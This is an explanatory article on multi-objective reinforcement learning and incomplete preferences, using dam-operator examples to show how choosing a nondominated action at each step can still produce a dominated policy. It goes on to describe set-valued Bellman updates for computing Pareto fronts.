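# Why choosing a nondominated action at every step can produce a dominated policy

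## Vector rewards, Pareto dominance and incomplete preferences

Many decisions involve several steps and more than one objective. A dam operator, for example, wants to generate electricity but also to supply water to farms downstream. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such problems. An agent (any system that picks actions) learns from experience how to act, and its designer scores each objective separately instead of adding the scores into one total. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophers and economists, studies the related problem of an agent whose preferences don't rank some pairs of options.

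An agent can choose, at every step, an action that no alternative beats on all objectives, and still end with a total that another course of action beats on all of them. In reinforcement learning, this problem arises when an agent tries to carry out one policy that someone has picked from a set of good policies. In decision theory, it appears as the money pump, a sequence of choices that leaves an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. The two fields use largely the same definitions under different names.

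### Rewards with one number per objective

The usual model is the Markov decision process. In each state the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent receives a reward after each transition. The model also includes a probability distribution over starting states, μ, and a discount factor, γ, which gives later rewards less weight. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) get the multi-objective version by changing only the reward, which becomes a vector with one number per objective.

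A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected vector return is

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π, μ ]

where r₁ is the reward vector after the first action, r₂ the reward vector after the second, and so on. E takes the average over every chance event, given that the agent follows π from a start state that μ supplies.

Suppose the dam's objectives are power and irrigation, in that order, and a two-step plan gives rewards of (1,0) and then (2,1). Without discounting (γ = 1, the usual choice for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps), the vector return is (3,1). With γ = ½, the second reward counts half as much, so the return is (2, ½). Rewards are added separately for each objective, so the addition doesn't determine how much power a unit of irrigation is worth.

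### Dominance and the Pareto front

Take three vector returns:

- A = (3,1)
- A− = (2,1)
- B = (1,3)

One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A dominates A−, since it gives the same irrigation and more power. A and B are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other, because A gives more power and B more irrigation. The same is true of A− and B. With a single objective, any policy is better than, worse than or equal to another from the same state, but with two objectives the order is only partial and can leave some pairs of policies unranked.

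A vector is nondominated if no available alternative dominates it, so a claim that a vector is nondominated must specify the alternatives. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, express this with a choice function that takes a set of options and returns every option that no other member of the set dominates. Given A− and B, it returns both. Given A, A− and B, it returns only A and B.

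The Pareto front of a state is the set of nondominated vector returns attainable from it. If only A, A− and B are attainable, the front consists of A and B. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines a policy as Pareto-optimal when no other policy's return dominates its own. Roijers and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies rather than their vectors, which makes little difference except that several policies can share one vector.

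### Why a preferential gap is not indifference

Now let an agent prefer one option to another exactly when the first dominates the second. It has no preference between A and B, but this is a preferential gap rather than indifference, a distinction Gustafsson (2022) draws in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Write X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". An agent is indifferent between X and Y if both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold, and has a preferential gap between them if neither holds. The axiom of Completeness requires at least one of the two to hold for every pair. Indifference is compatible with this axiom, but a gap violates it, so an agent with a gap has incomplete preferences. Completeness is also one of the four axioms in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem states when an agent can be represented as maximising expected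 utility, and does not state that other agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

The definition alone makes no practical difference. Gustafsson points out that one could take a complete set of preferences, replace every indifference with a gap, and get an agent no easier to exploit than before. The distinction matters because indifference and gaps can respond differently to a small improvement. If an agent is indifferent between two options and one improves slightly, the agent now prefers the improved one. If the agent instead has a gap between them, it may still prefer neither after the improvement.

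The three vectors show this. The agent has no preference between A− and B. Improving A− to A adds one unit of power without making anything else worse, and the agent prefers A to A−, but it still does not prefer A to B. If it had been indifferent between A− and B, it would prefer A to B. Gustafsson describes the same pattern in reverse, "souring" A to A−, and writes it as A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A, where ≻ is strict preference and ∥ is a gap in preference.

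Gustafsson has to assume that if some slightly worse version of X leaves the gap between X and Y in place, some slightly worse version of Y does too. Pareto dominance guarantees this, because two incomparable vectors each lead on some objective, and a small enough reduction preserves that lead. For instance, lowering B to (1,2) leaves it incomparable with A. Large changes can close the gap, as when A− is raised to (2,3) and dominates B.

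Vector rewards fit a general framework that economists use for incomplete preferences, called multi-utility. As *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes it, an agent has a family of utility functions, and X is at least as good as Y only if every function in the family gives X at least as much utility as Y. If the family contains only "amount of power" and "amount of irrigation", the result is the Pareto ordering above.

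### Fixing the trade-off, or leaving it open

A weighted sum would make A, A− and B comparable. If power has weight w, strictly between 0 and 1, and irrigation has weight 1 − w, then A scores 1 + 2w, A− scores 1 + w, and B scores 3 − 2w.

| Weight w on power | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | B, A, A− |
| exactly 1/2 | A and B tie, then A− |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | A, B, A− |
| exactly 2/3 | A, then A− and B tie |
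| above 2/3 | A, A−, B |

Each row is a complete ranking. The tie between A and B at w = 1/2 is indifference rather than incomparability, because B is strictly preferred once A is replaced with the worse option A−. A− never ranks first, because A scores higher at every weight.

Fixing w also greatly simplifies the sequential problem. Weighting the total reward gives the same result as adding up the weighted rewards from each step, so the designer can weight the reward at each step and solve an ordinary decision process with one objective. Some researchers think one objective is always enough. Roijers and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", according to which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal.

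The case for leaving w open is partly practical. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution, where the cost of pollution depends on the constantly changing market price of credits. Replanning a complex network every day may be infeasible. A planner can instead compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for any price, then select from it when the price is known. In another of their cases, the weights are never known. A new train line would spoil a view, and either the person deciding cannot put a number on the loss or the decision belongs to a committee whose members disagree. People often find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, so the algorithm computes the front and the user picks from it.

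Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, object to the common practice of adjusting the weights by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable. This tries only a few of the possible weightings, and it leaves the engineer to settle priorities that belong to, say, the government responsible for the reservoir. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) adds, citing Booth and colleagues (2023), that designers can overfit a hand-tuned reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the reward a vector for another reason, so that a trade-off between safety and efficiency, for example, stays explicit.

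Weighted sums also rule out some nondominated policies. If a policy with return (1.8, 1.8) is added to a menu that already holds A and B, neither dominates it, and a user who dislikes lopsided results might well choose it. But its weighted sum is 1.8 for every w, while the better of A and B always scores at least 2, so no choice of w selects it.

Researchers disagree about whether the openness is only temporary. Roijers and colleagues assume that the user eventually collapses the vector to a single number, even if the function for doing so stays implicit. On that view, the ranking is missing because nobody has worked it out yet, which is the most natural example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy terms "uniquely resolvable" incompleteness. Benavoli and colleagues think that some alternatives really are incomparable to the person choosing. They suggest that a person forced to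 choose may improvise a weight, and a different one each time. If w varies around 1/2, the same person picks A over B on one occasion and B over A on the next. An observer who assumes a single utility function will attribute this to error, although both choices are consistent with the person's two utilities. Dominance is calculated the same way on either view, but the views differ on whether an agent *ought* to have a fixed w.

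### Chance, time and memory

Transitions are deterministic if each action in each state leads to exactly one next state, and random otherwise. If the transitions and the policy are deterministic and the start state is fixed, V(π) is the return the agent gets on every run. If transitions are random, V(π) is an average, which may not equal the return from any single run. For example, an action that leads to A or B with equal probability has an expected vector return of (2,2), which dominates A−, even though one of the two possible outcomes, B, does not.

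Whether to compare policies by their expected (average) vector returns depends on the use. Hayes and colleagues imagine a commuter whose employer tolerates some lateness as long as the commuter is usually on time. This commuter can judge a route by its average outcome. A commuter who is fined for every late arrival has to evaluate each day's outcome first and then average those evaluations.

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same circumstances, while a randomised one may choose its action at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a nonstationary one may also depend on the time or the history. With one objective, neither distinction matters much, since some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in the infinite-horizon discounted setting. An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper by D. J. White shows that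 both distinctions matter with several objectives. It has a single state and three actions, with rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), and the process runs forever with γ = 0.9.

- Always taking the action that pays (3,0) returns (30, 0), and always taking the one that pays (0,3) returns (0, 30).
- Always taking the action that pays (1,1) returns (10, 10).
- Alternating between (3,0) and (0,3), starting with (3,0), returns about (15.8, 14.2).

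None of the three deterministic stationary policies dominates another. If the agent can keep track of time, however, alternating between (3,0) and (0,3) dominates the steady (1,1) policy whenever γ exceeds 1/2. A randomised policy that tosses a fair coin once at the start, then chooses either (3,0) or (0,3) forever, also dominates it, with an expected vector return of (15, 15). Roijers and colleagues give the general result that, if the designer permits randomisation, mixtures of deterministic stationary policies can match or dominate any other policy.

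So the Pareto front depends on which policies the designer allows, and there can be good reasons to exclude those that choose by coin toss. The coin-toss policy averages (15, 15), but each run yields either (30, 0) or (0, 30). Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should consider a reservoir policy with some chance of flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes.

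### Nondominated from where

With a single objective, one policy can be best from every state, so the designer doesn't need to specify where the process starts. With several objectives, the designer must specify this, because whether a policy is dominated can depend on the distribution of starting states, μ. Suppose there are two states, left and right, and in each the agent can finish with either A, which returns (3,1), or A−, which returns (2,1). If the process always starts on the left and never visits the right, a policy that takes A on the left and A− on the right returns (3,1), and nothing dominates it. If one run in ten starts on the right, the same policy returns (2.9,1) on average, and the policy of always taking A dominates it. Roijers and colleagues therefore insist on specifying μ accurately.

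Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, also define Pareto optimality relative to a start distribution, and warn that a policy optimal in this sense may not be Pareto optimal from every state. They contrast this with the more lenient definition in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023), where a policy is dominated only if some rival does at least as well on every objective from every state, and strictly better on at least one objective from at least one state. Under that definition, a policy that does strictly better than every rival on one objective from one state is nondominated, even if a rival dominates it when values are averaged over the start distribution μ.

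The ordinary, stricter standard compares V(π), the policy's value vector from the start, with the value vectors of all other policies the designer admits. An action can be nondominated among the options at a later state and still belong to a policy that is dominated under this standard.

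## How nondominated steps add up to a dominated policy

The failure can occur with only two decisions. At the first state, the dam operator can take A, which returns (3,1) and ends the process, or move on to a second state. At the second state, the operator can take A−, which returns (2,1), or B, which returns (1,3). Moving on gives zero reward, transitions are deterministic, and γ = 1. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, use a tree of this shape, which decision theorists also interpret as a money pump.

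| Policy | Vector return | Status from the first state |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | (3,1) | nondominated |
| Move on, then take B | (1,3) | nondominated |
| Move on, then take A− | (2,1) | dominated by taking A |

Suppose the agent chooses one step at a time. At the first state, taking A leads to (3,1). Moving on can lead to (1,3), which (3,1) does not dominate, so moving on is nondominated. At the second state, only A− and B remain. Neither dominates the other, so both are nondominated and the agent may take A−. It then ends with (2,1) after passing up (3,1), losing one unit of power and gaining no irrigation.

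Only the prospect of B justified moving on, but the agent need not take B at the second state. By then A, the only option that dominates A−, is no longer available, so the agent cannot detect the loss by comparing the remaining options. An agent that tosses a fair coin between incomparable actions ends at A− in a quarter of its runs. Its expected vector return is (2.25, 1.5). Taking A in three-quarters of the runs and B in the rest would give (2.5, 1.5).

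### Three meanings of "nondominated action"

An action could count as nondominated because of its immediate reward, the returns attainable after it, or its place in a policy that is nondominated from the start. An agent that applies any of these tests to one action at a time can still produce a dominated policy.

Comparing actions by immediate reward is the weakest test, and it fails even with a single objective. Suppose one action gives a reward of (1,0) and ends the process, while another gives (0,0) and leads with certainty to a reward of (5,5). The first action dominates the second on immediate reward, but the policy that takes the first action is dominated. The usual fix is to count future rewards as well.

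The agent in the two-step tree used a test that counts future rewards. An action passes if at least one return attainable after it is nondominated among all the returns attainable from the current state. Moving on passes because it can lead to B, and A− then passes because A is no longer attainable. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) use this test for exploration during learning. Their agent drops every action that fails and picks at random among the rest. They warn against picking at random once the agent is supposed to carry out a chosen trade-off.

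A stricter version would allow an action only if *every* return attainable after it is nondominated. This would rule out moving on, because it can lead to A−. The agent would avoid dominated returns, but it could never obtain B, and in other problems no action would be allowed.

It looks more promising to accept an action only if it belongs to a policy that is nondominated from the start and that reaches the state where the action is taken. The second condition is needed because a policy specifies an action even for states it never visits. For example, "take A at the first state and A− at the second" is a nondominated policy with return (3,1), so A− would pass without the second condition, even though this policy never reaches the second state. With the condition, A− fails and B passes, which is the right answer for this tree.

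The test still fails in general, because two actions can belong to different nondominated policies. Suppose the dam operator makes one decision in spring and one in summer. In spring, generating power yields (2,0) and irrigating yields (0,1). In summer, generating yields (3,0) and irrigating again yields (0,1).

| Spring | Summer | Vector return |
|---|---|---|
| generate | generate | (5,0) |
| irrigate | generate | (3,1) |
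| generate | irrigate | (2,1) |
| irrigate | irrigate | (0,2) |

Only (2,1) is dominated, by (3,1). Its policy combines generating in spring, from the policy that returns (5,0), with irrigating in summer, from the policy that returns (0,2). Both of those policies are nondominated, and both reach the summer decision. Producing a unit of irrigation means giving up two units of power in spring but three in summer, so an operator who irrigates only in summer ends up with one less unit of power than one who irrigates only in spring, and no more irrigation. Van Moffaert and Nowé give a larger example on a grid, in which every move of a dominated path lies on some Pareto-optimal path.

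The agent has to check whether an action continues a *single* nondominated policy that agrees with everything it has done so far. If the agent generated in spring, the only such policy also generates in summer. When transitions are deterministic, an agent that passes this check at every step carries out a nondominated policy. When transitions are random, it can still carry out a dominated one, because it may follow different policies on different branches.

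### The one-way principle

Nondominance carries over in one direction, from the whole policy to its parts. A history is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a policy's continuation is what it does from then on. If a policy is nondominated from the start, its continuation is nondominated at every history the policy reaches with positive probability.

The proof swaps one continuation for another. Let policy π reach history h, which is t steps long, with probability p > 0. Write C(π, h) for the expected vector return that π collects from h onwards, discounted back to the moment of h. Then

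V(π) = K + γᵗ · p · C(π, h)

where K collects everything else: the rewards before step t, and all later rewards on runs that do not pass through h. This split is possible because expected vector returns obey a recursion. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, prove that a policy's value at a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the rest of the policy at the next state, separately for each objective. (They work with costs, which only reverses the signs.) Applying the recursion t times gives the formula above.

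Now suppose that some other continuation σ dominates what π does from h. Let π′ be the policy that copies π everywhere except after h, where it follows σ. K stays the same, so

V(π′) − V(π) = γᵗ · p · [ C(σ, h) − C(π, h) ]

The bracketed term is at least zero on every objective and above zero on at least one, and γᵗ · p is positive, so π′ dominates π.

The size of the improvement depends on p. If p is zero, a better continuation changes nothing, so the principle covers only histories that the policy can reach. In the earlier example, p is zero for the right-hand state when no run starts there.

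The two-step tree shows that the converse is false. Taking A− is a nondominated continuation at the second state, but the policy that leads to it is dominated from the first state.

Without assuming any probabilities or utilities, Huntley and Troffaes trace this asymmetry to two properties that a rule for choosing among options may have. The first is that an option the rule rejects from a small set stays rejected when more options are added. Dominance has this property, since whatever dominated the option is still in the larger set. This property and two more technical conditions are what it takes for every acceptable plan to remain acceptable in each later part of the tree that it reaches.

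The converse needs a stronger property. If a subset contains any option that is acceptable in the full set, then the options acceptable when the subset is considered alone must be exactly its members that are acceptable in the full set. Dominance lacks this property, because A− and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only A and B are acceptable when A is added. Huntley and Troffaes note that a rule has the stronger property exactly when it amounts to picking the top of a complete ranking, with ties allowed.

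The principle implies that an agent that chooses a nondominated policy at the start and keeps to it never has to do something it then disprefers. Any continuation it preferred would dominate the planned one, and none does. In the two-step tree, an agent that moved on in order to get B later chooses between A− and B. It has a preferential gap between them, so taking B goes against no preference. Taking A− would not go against a preference at that point either, so the agent needs to remember which policy it is carrying out, or at least what its earlier choices ruled out.

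### What the principle depends on

The proof relied on the fact that, with averages, improving one branch improves the total by the same amount multiplied by that branch's probability. This does not hold for some reasonable ways of judging policies.

Suppose the operator wants to be fair to both groups of users, and so ranks policies by the lower of their two average returns. Half of all runs return (4,0) without any decision. The other half reach a state where the operator can choose (0,4) or (2,2). When planning from the start, the operator prefers (0,4), because the average over all runs is then (2,2), while choosing (2,2) would make it (3,1). But an operator who has reached that state and looks only ahead prefers (2,2), because its lower number is 2 rather than 0. The best plan from the start therefore requires an action that the operator no longer prefers by then.

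Similar failures occur when the agent has one objective but knows the probabilities only roughly. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) examines several choice rules for this case. Backward induction solves a decision tree from the end, discarding whatever the rule rejects at each later state. This gives the right answer only if no rejected continuation belongs to an acceptable plan. It works for maximality, which rejects an option if a rival has a higher expected value under every probability distribution the agent considers possible, and for E-admissibility, which keeps the options that are best under at least one such distribution. It fails for Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, and for interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its highest possible expected value is below a rival's lowest.

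Plain averages are sufficient, but not necessary, for a nondominated policy to stay nondominated over time. *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018) shows that when an investor weighs expected gain against risk, an efficient trading strategy stays on the efficient frontier as time passes. However, the weights on gain and risk that would select that strategy change with time and the state of the market.

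The proof also assumed that the designer permits the improved policy π′. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines Pareto optimality relative to a stated class of policies, and π′ can fall outside a class that is too narrow. This can happen with the spring and summer decisions. Suppose half of all runs start in spring and half in summer, and the designer permits only deterministic stationary policies, which must do the same thing every summer.

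| Spring | Summer | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| generate | generate | (4, 0) |
| irrigate | generate | (3, 0.5) |
| generate | irrigate | (1, 1) |
| irrigate | irrigate | (0, 1.5) |

None of these averages dominates another, so the policy that generates in spring and irrigates in summer is now nondominated in its class. Yet it still returns (2,1) on runs that start in spring, where (3,1) is attainable. Reaching (3,1) requires generating in summer, and a stationary policy that does this must also generate on runs that start in summer. A policy that remembers how the run began can irrigate in spring and generate the following summer, but irrigate on runs that start in summer. It averages (1.5, 1), which dominates the first policy's average of (1,1).

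Feinstein and colleagues describe a related problem with policies that use only the current state and the time. Their example has two states and two actions, and the action determines only which of two costs the agent incurs. From either state, the agent can confine its costs to the first objective by always choosing one action, or to the second by always choosing the other. But no single policy of this kind can achieve the first outcome from one starting state and the second from the other, because it keeps no record of the starting state.

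Randomisation can replace memory. Feinstein and colleagues cite a 2006 theorem by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger showing that randomised policies that ignore history attain every Pareto-optimal vector that history-dependent policies attain. According to *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019), stationary randomised policies are enough if all the objectives share one discount factor. In the seasonal example, an operator who always irrigates in spring and tosses a fair coin to choose the action each summer also averages (1.5, 1). So a designer who permits randomisation can keep the principle without using history, but one who rules it out, for reasons like those in medicine or flood control, has to let the policy use memory.

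### Complete rankings as a test of the diagnosis

If incomplete preferences cause the failure, completing them should remove it. Fixed weights on the same two objectives complete them. With weight w on power and 1 − w on irrigation, the agent moves on only if B scores at least as high as A, which requires w to be 1/2 or less. It takes A− at the second state only if A− scores at least as high as B, which requires w to be 2/3 or more. No weight meets both conditions, so an agent with fixed weights never moves on and then takes A−.

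Ties don't produce a dominated policy either. At w = 1/2, the agent is indifferent between taking A and moving on, but if it moves on, it strictly prefers B to A−. At w = 2/3, it would be indifferent between A− and B, but it never reaches that choice because it strictly prefers A at the first state.

The result holds for any number of steps and with random transitions. Using the same weights at every state reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single objective, so choosing an optimal action at each state maximises the whole weighted sum. Li and colleagues prove that any mixture of tied optimal actions is also optimal, so the agent can break ties in any way. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights must be nondominated, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

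The weights must be strictly positive. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a zero weight guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy is better on *every* objective. In one of its examples, two actions give rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the actions tie, and an agent can choose the first even though the second dominates it.

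The agent also has to use the same weights at every step. An agent that uses w = 0.4 at the first state moves on, and if it then uses w = 0.7 at the second, it takes A−. It ends up with the dominated policy even though its preferences are complete at each moment. The same can happen to a person who improvises a new weight for each choice, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest people do.

Weights are only one way to complete the preferences. Any complete and transitive ranking that puts A above A− also prevents the agent from moving on from A and then taking A−. The agent moves on only if B ranks at least as high as A, and then takes A− only if A− ranks at least as high as B. By transitivity, A− would then rank at least as high as A, which contradicts the ranking. By the same reasoning, completing the preferences in this way keeps an agent from following a dominated policy in any tree without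 chance where the payoffs come at the end.

When outcomes depend on chance, even a complete ranking can lead to a dominated policy. The operator who ranks policies by the lower of two averages has a complete ranking. Suppose this operator is offered a sure (3.1, 1.1) at the start instead of the gamble described above. The operator turns it down because the gamble, if followed by (0,4), averages (2,2). On reaching the later state, the operator switches to (2,2) and so averages (3,1), which the sure option dominates. This happens because the lower of two averages does not add up across the branches of a gamble. A weighted sum with fixed positive weights does add up, and it also gives a complete ranking, so it avoids both problems.

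The failure can also occur with a single objective. Suppose the operator cares only about power but has two rainfall forecasts and no view about which is right. The two numbers in each vector are now expected power under the two forecasts, so A yields 3 under one and 1 under the other. An operator who rejects an option only when another is at least as good under both forecasts and better under one faces the same two-step tree and can again end at A−. Huntley and Troffaes observe that maximality and E-admissibility, which both concern a single payoff, also fail in the converse direction because they lack a complete ranking. In the two-step tree, the failure arises because the agent's preferences leave A− and B unranked, whether the reason is a second objective or a second forecast.

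### What fixed weights leave out

Fixed weights provide this safety by restricting what the agent can obtain. Suppose the second state had a third option with the balanced return (1.8, 1.8), which no weights select. Moving on and taking it would be a nondominated policy as long as the designer excludes randomisation, but an agent with fixed weights would never do so. The front is non-convex here, meaning that this point lies below the straight line from A to B. More generally, Qiu and colleagues prove that with deterministic policies, maximising weighted sums yields only nondominated policies but may not yield all of them.

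If the designer permits randomisation, tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of (2,2), which dominates (1.8, 1.8). Qiu and colleagues show that the attainable vectors then form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that every nondominated policy maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

Selecting a particular policy can still be difficult. Every mixture of A and B scores 2 at w = 1/2, and at any other weight one of the two pure options beats all the mixtures. So a user who wants (2,2) and sets w = 1/2 may get A, B or any mixture of them, depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie. To get (2,2) reliably, or (1.8, 1.8) without randomizing, the user has to specify the vector, and the agent needs a way to target it.

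## Computing every nondominated return with set-valued Bellman equations

Before a user can choose a target vector, a planner has to work out which vectors the agent can attain. With one objective, the planner's main tool is the Bellman equation, which relates the best value of a state to the best values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and Σ adds over the possible next states. The planner can start with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly update the values using the right-hand side. This is called value iteration.

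With several objectives, there may be no single best vector for "max" to return. D. J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) therefore gives each state a set of vectors instead of a number. In the notation of Van Moffaert and Nowé, slightly simplified, the equation becomes

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) ⊕ γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ND( ∪ₐ Q(s,a) )

The symbol ∪ₐ pools the sets of all the actions, ND removes every dominated vector from the pool, and ⊕ adds one vector to each member of a set. The sum Σ combines sets by taking one vector from each next state's set, weighting it by that state's probability and adding the results, for every possible combination of vectors. With one objective, ND keeps only the largest number, so the formula reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation. Repeating White's update is often called Pareto value iteration.

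### One update, step by step

Suppose the dam operator has two choices in spring. Generating power gives an immediate reward of (1,0), and the summer is then wet or dry with equal probability. Emptying the reservoir for irrigation gives (0,4) and ends the process. In a wet summer, the operator can choose a final return of (8,0), (4,8) or (4,4). In a dry summer, the choices are (4,0) and (0,4). Let γ = ½.

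The update starts with the summer states. It pools the three returns of the wet summer and removes (4,4), which (4,8) dominates. It keeps both returns of the dry summer because neither dominates the other. The update then pairs each remaining wet return with each dry one, averages the pair, discounts the average and adds the spring reward.

| Wet summer | Dry summer | Average | Discounted | Plus (1,0) |
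|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8,0) | (4,0) | (6,0) | (3,0) | (4,0) |
| (8,0) | (0,4) | (4,2) | (2,1) | (3,1) |
| (4,8) | (4,0) | (4,4) | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| (4,8) | (0,4) | (2,6) | (1,3) | (2,3) |

The last column is the set for generating in spring. Adding (0,4) to it and removing (3,1), which (3,2) dominates, leaves the Pareto front from spring: (4,0), (3,2), (2,3) and (0,4).

By the one-way principle, any policy that used (4,4) would improve by switching to (4,8), so the planner can safely discard (4,4) early. It must keep both (8,0) and (4,8) for the wet summer, because the overall return (4,0) requires the first and (3,2) requires the second. The planner also has to remove dominated vectors again at each earlier state, because nondominated vectors can combine into a dominated one, such as (3,1).

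### Memory and convergence

White's update picks a continuation separately for each next state, even if two next states later lead to the same state. Suppose a wet spring and a dry spring are equally likely and both lead, without reward or discounting, to the same summer state, which offers (4,0) or (0,4). One combination takes (4,0) after a wet spring and (0,4) after a dry one, for an average of (2,2). A deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the date can't do this, because the summer choice depends on the spring weather. The sets therefore describe the returns that policies with memory can attain. Mifrani has since published a counterexample to White's method for finite horizons, along with a correction that the software guide *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* adopts.

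Feinstein and colleagues replace the set of vectors for each state with one set of functions, each giving one policy's value at every state. They take a function in this set, add one decision before it (possibly a random one), and compute the resulting values. Doing this for every function and every decision rule gives back the same set, so the set is a fixed point. Since each function comes from a single policy, both routes into the summer state have the same continuation.

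With one objective and discounting, repeated updates converge because each one multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ. Updates on sets don't always have this property. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) iterates sets of values for decision problems with constraints and proves convergence without it. The planner starts with sets that are large enough to contain every correct value and chosen so that the first update stays inside them. Each later update then stays inside the previous one, and the shrinking sets converge to the correct ones.

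### Why policies that change over time appear

White's update also produces nonstationary policies, as in the earlier process with one state, rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), and γ = 0.9. Starting from zero, the first update returns the three rewards, none of which dominates another. The second update adds each reward to 0.9 times each of these vectors, which makes nine candidates. It discards only (1.9, 1.9), which comes from taking the (1,1) action twice. Taking (3,0) and then (0,3) gives (3, 2.7), which dominates it.

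Alternating like this forever gives the return that, as noted earlier, dominates the steady (1,1) policy's (10,10):

( 3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²) ) ≈ (15.8, 14.2)

A table with one action per state cannot represent alternating between actions here, because there is only one state. Roijers and colleagues point out that a planner with a finite horizon can keep a separate table for each time step, but an infinite horizon would require infinitely many tables.

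A coin toss gives (15,15) on average, which doesn't dominate alternation because alternation yields more power. A deterministic policy can obtain (15,15) on every run by taking (3,0) whenever its discounted reward fits within the power still needed to reach 15, and (0,3) otherwise. This policy generates for six steps, irrigates for five and generates once more, which brings it within 0.002 units of its power target. Because γ is above ½, later steps can always make up the rest.

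### How fast the sets grow

In this small process the front has 3 vectors after one update, 8 after two and 18 after three. After n updates it has at least 2ⁿ, because there are 2ⁿ plans that use only (3,0) and (0,3), and with γ = 0.9 each gives a different nondominated vector. At any given step, these plans all add the same discounted amount to one objective or the other, so their returns have the same sum across the two objectives and none can dominate another. A plan that uses (1,1) at any step has a lower sum, so it can't dominate them either.

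Stopping after n updates leaves out at most 30 × 0.9ⁿ units of return on either objective. Reducing that bound to less than half a unit takes 39 updates, and by then the front has more than 500 billion vectors. White expected a modest number of updates to give an acceptable approximation, but Roijers and colleagues consider the method feasible only for small problems.

Random transitions make the sets grow faster. If an action can lead to b next states with m vectors each, the update must consider mᵇ combinations for that action. With two actions per state and two possible next states per action, the upper limit on the size of a state's set is 2 after one update, then 8, 128 and 32,768 after the next three. Removing dominated vectors usually keeps the sets below this limit, but doesn't guarantee that they stay small. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming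 with Limited Precision*, show that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in the vast majority of interesting cases.

### Keeping fewer vectors

Mandow and colleagues respond by running White's algorithm at limited precision. Suppose the planner rounds every number in the one-state process down to a multiple of 0.1. Power then has at most 301 possible values between 0 and 30. A nondominated set of two-objective vectors can contain only one vector for each value of power, so it has at most 301 vectors. Rounding reduces accuracy, since each update can lose up to 0.1, and with γ = 0.9 these losses can add up to 1. A rounded vector may also not be the exact return of any policy.

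A planner can instead keep only the vectors that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives, which together form the convex hull. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) does this at every state. In the one-state process, only (30,0) and (0,30) need to remain, because at every weight one of them is best or tied for best. In *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Rodriguez-Soto (2026) recalls the general result that deterministic stationary policies are enough to cover every weighting, and a finite process has only finitely many of these policies.

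Roijers and colleagues observe that the convex hull is sufficient if the user ranks policies by a weighted sum, or accepts randomisation and judges policies by their averages. The full Pareto front is needed only when policies must be deterministic and the user's ranking may not be a weighted sum. In that case, the hull leaves out compromises the user may want, such as (1.8, 1.8).

Wiering and de Jong (2007) instead remove nonstationary policies. After each update, their algorithm, CON-MODP, checks that a policy takes the same action every time it visits a state. If a candidate breaks this rule only at the state being updated, the algorithm repairs it by repeating the current action on every later visit to that state. If the candidate breaks the rule at any other state, the algorithm discards it. In the one-state process, "take (3,0) now and (0,3) next time" becomes "always take (3,0)". The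 method works only with deterministic transitions, and its front includes (10,10), which alternating between (3,0) and (0,3) would dominate. An operator who needs predictable behaviour may find this acceptable, but the planner should label the result as a front of stationary policies.

### Unfinished paths and false domination

White's infinite-horizon method relies on discounting to keep the totals finite, but discounting can change which policies make up the front. d'Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, drop discounting and study an agent that learns a table of nondominated paths from experience. They identify three ways such an agent can discard good paths by comparing them too early or on unequal terms.

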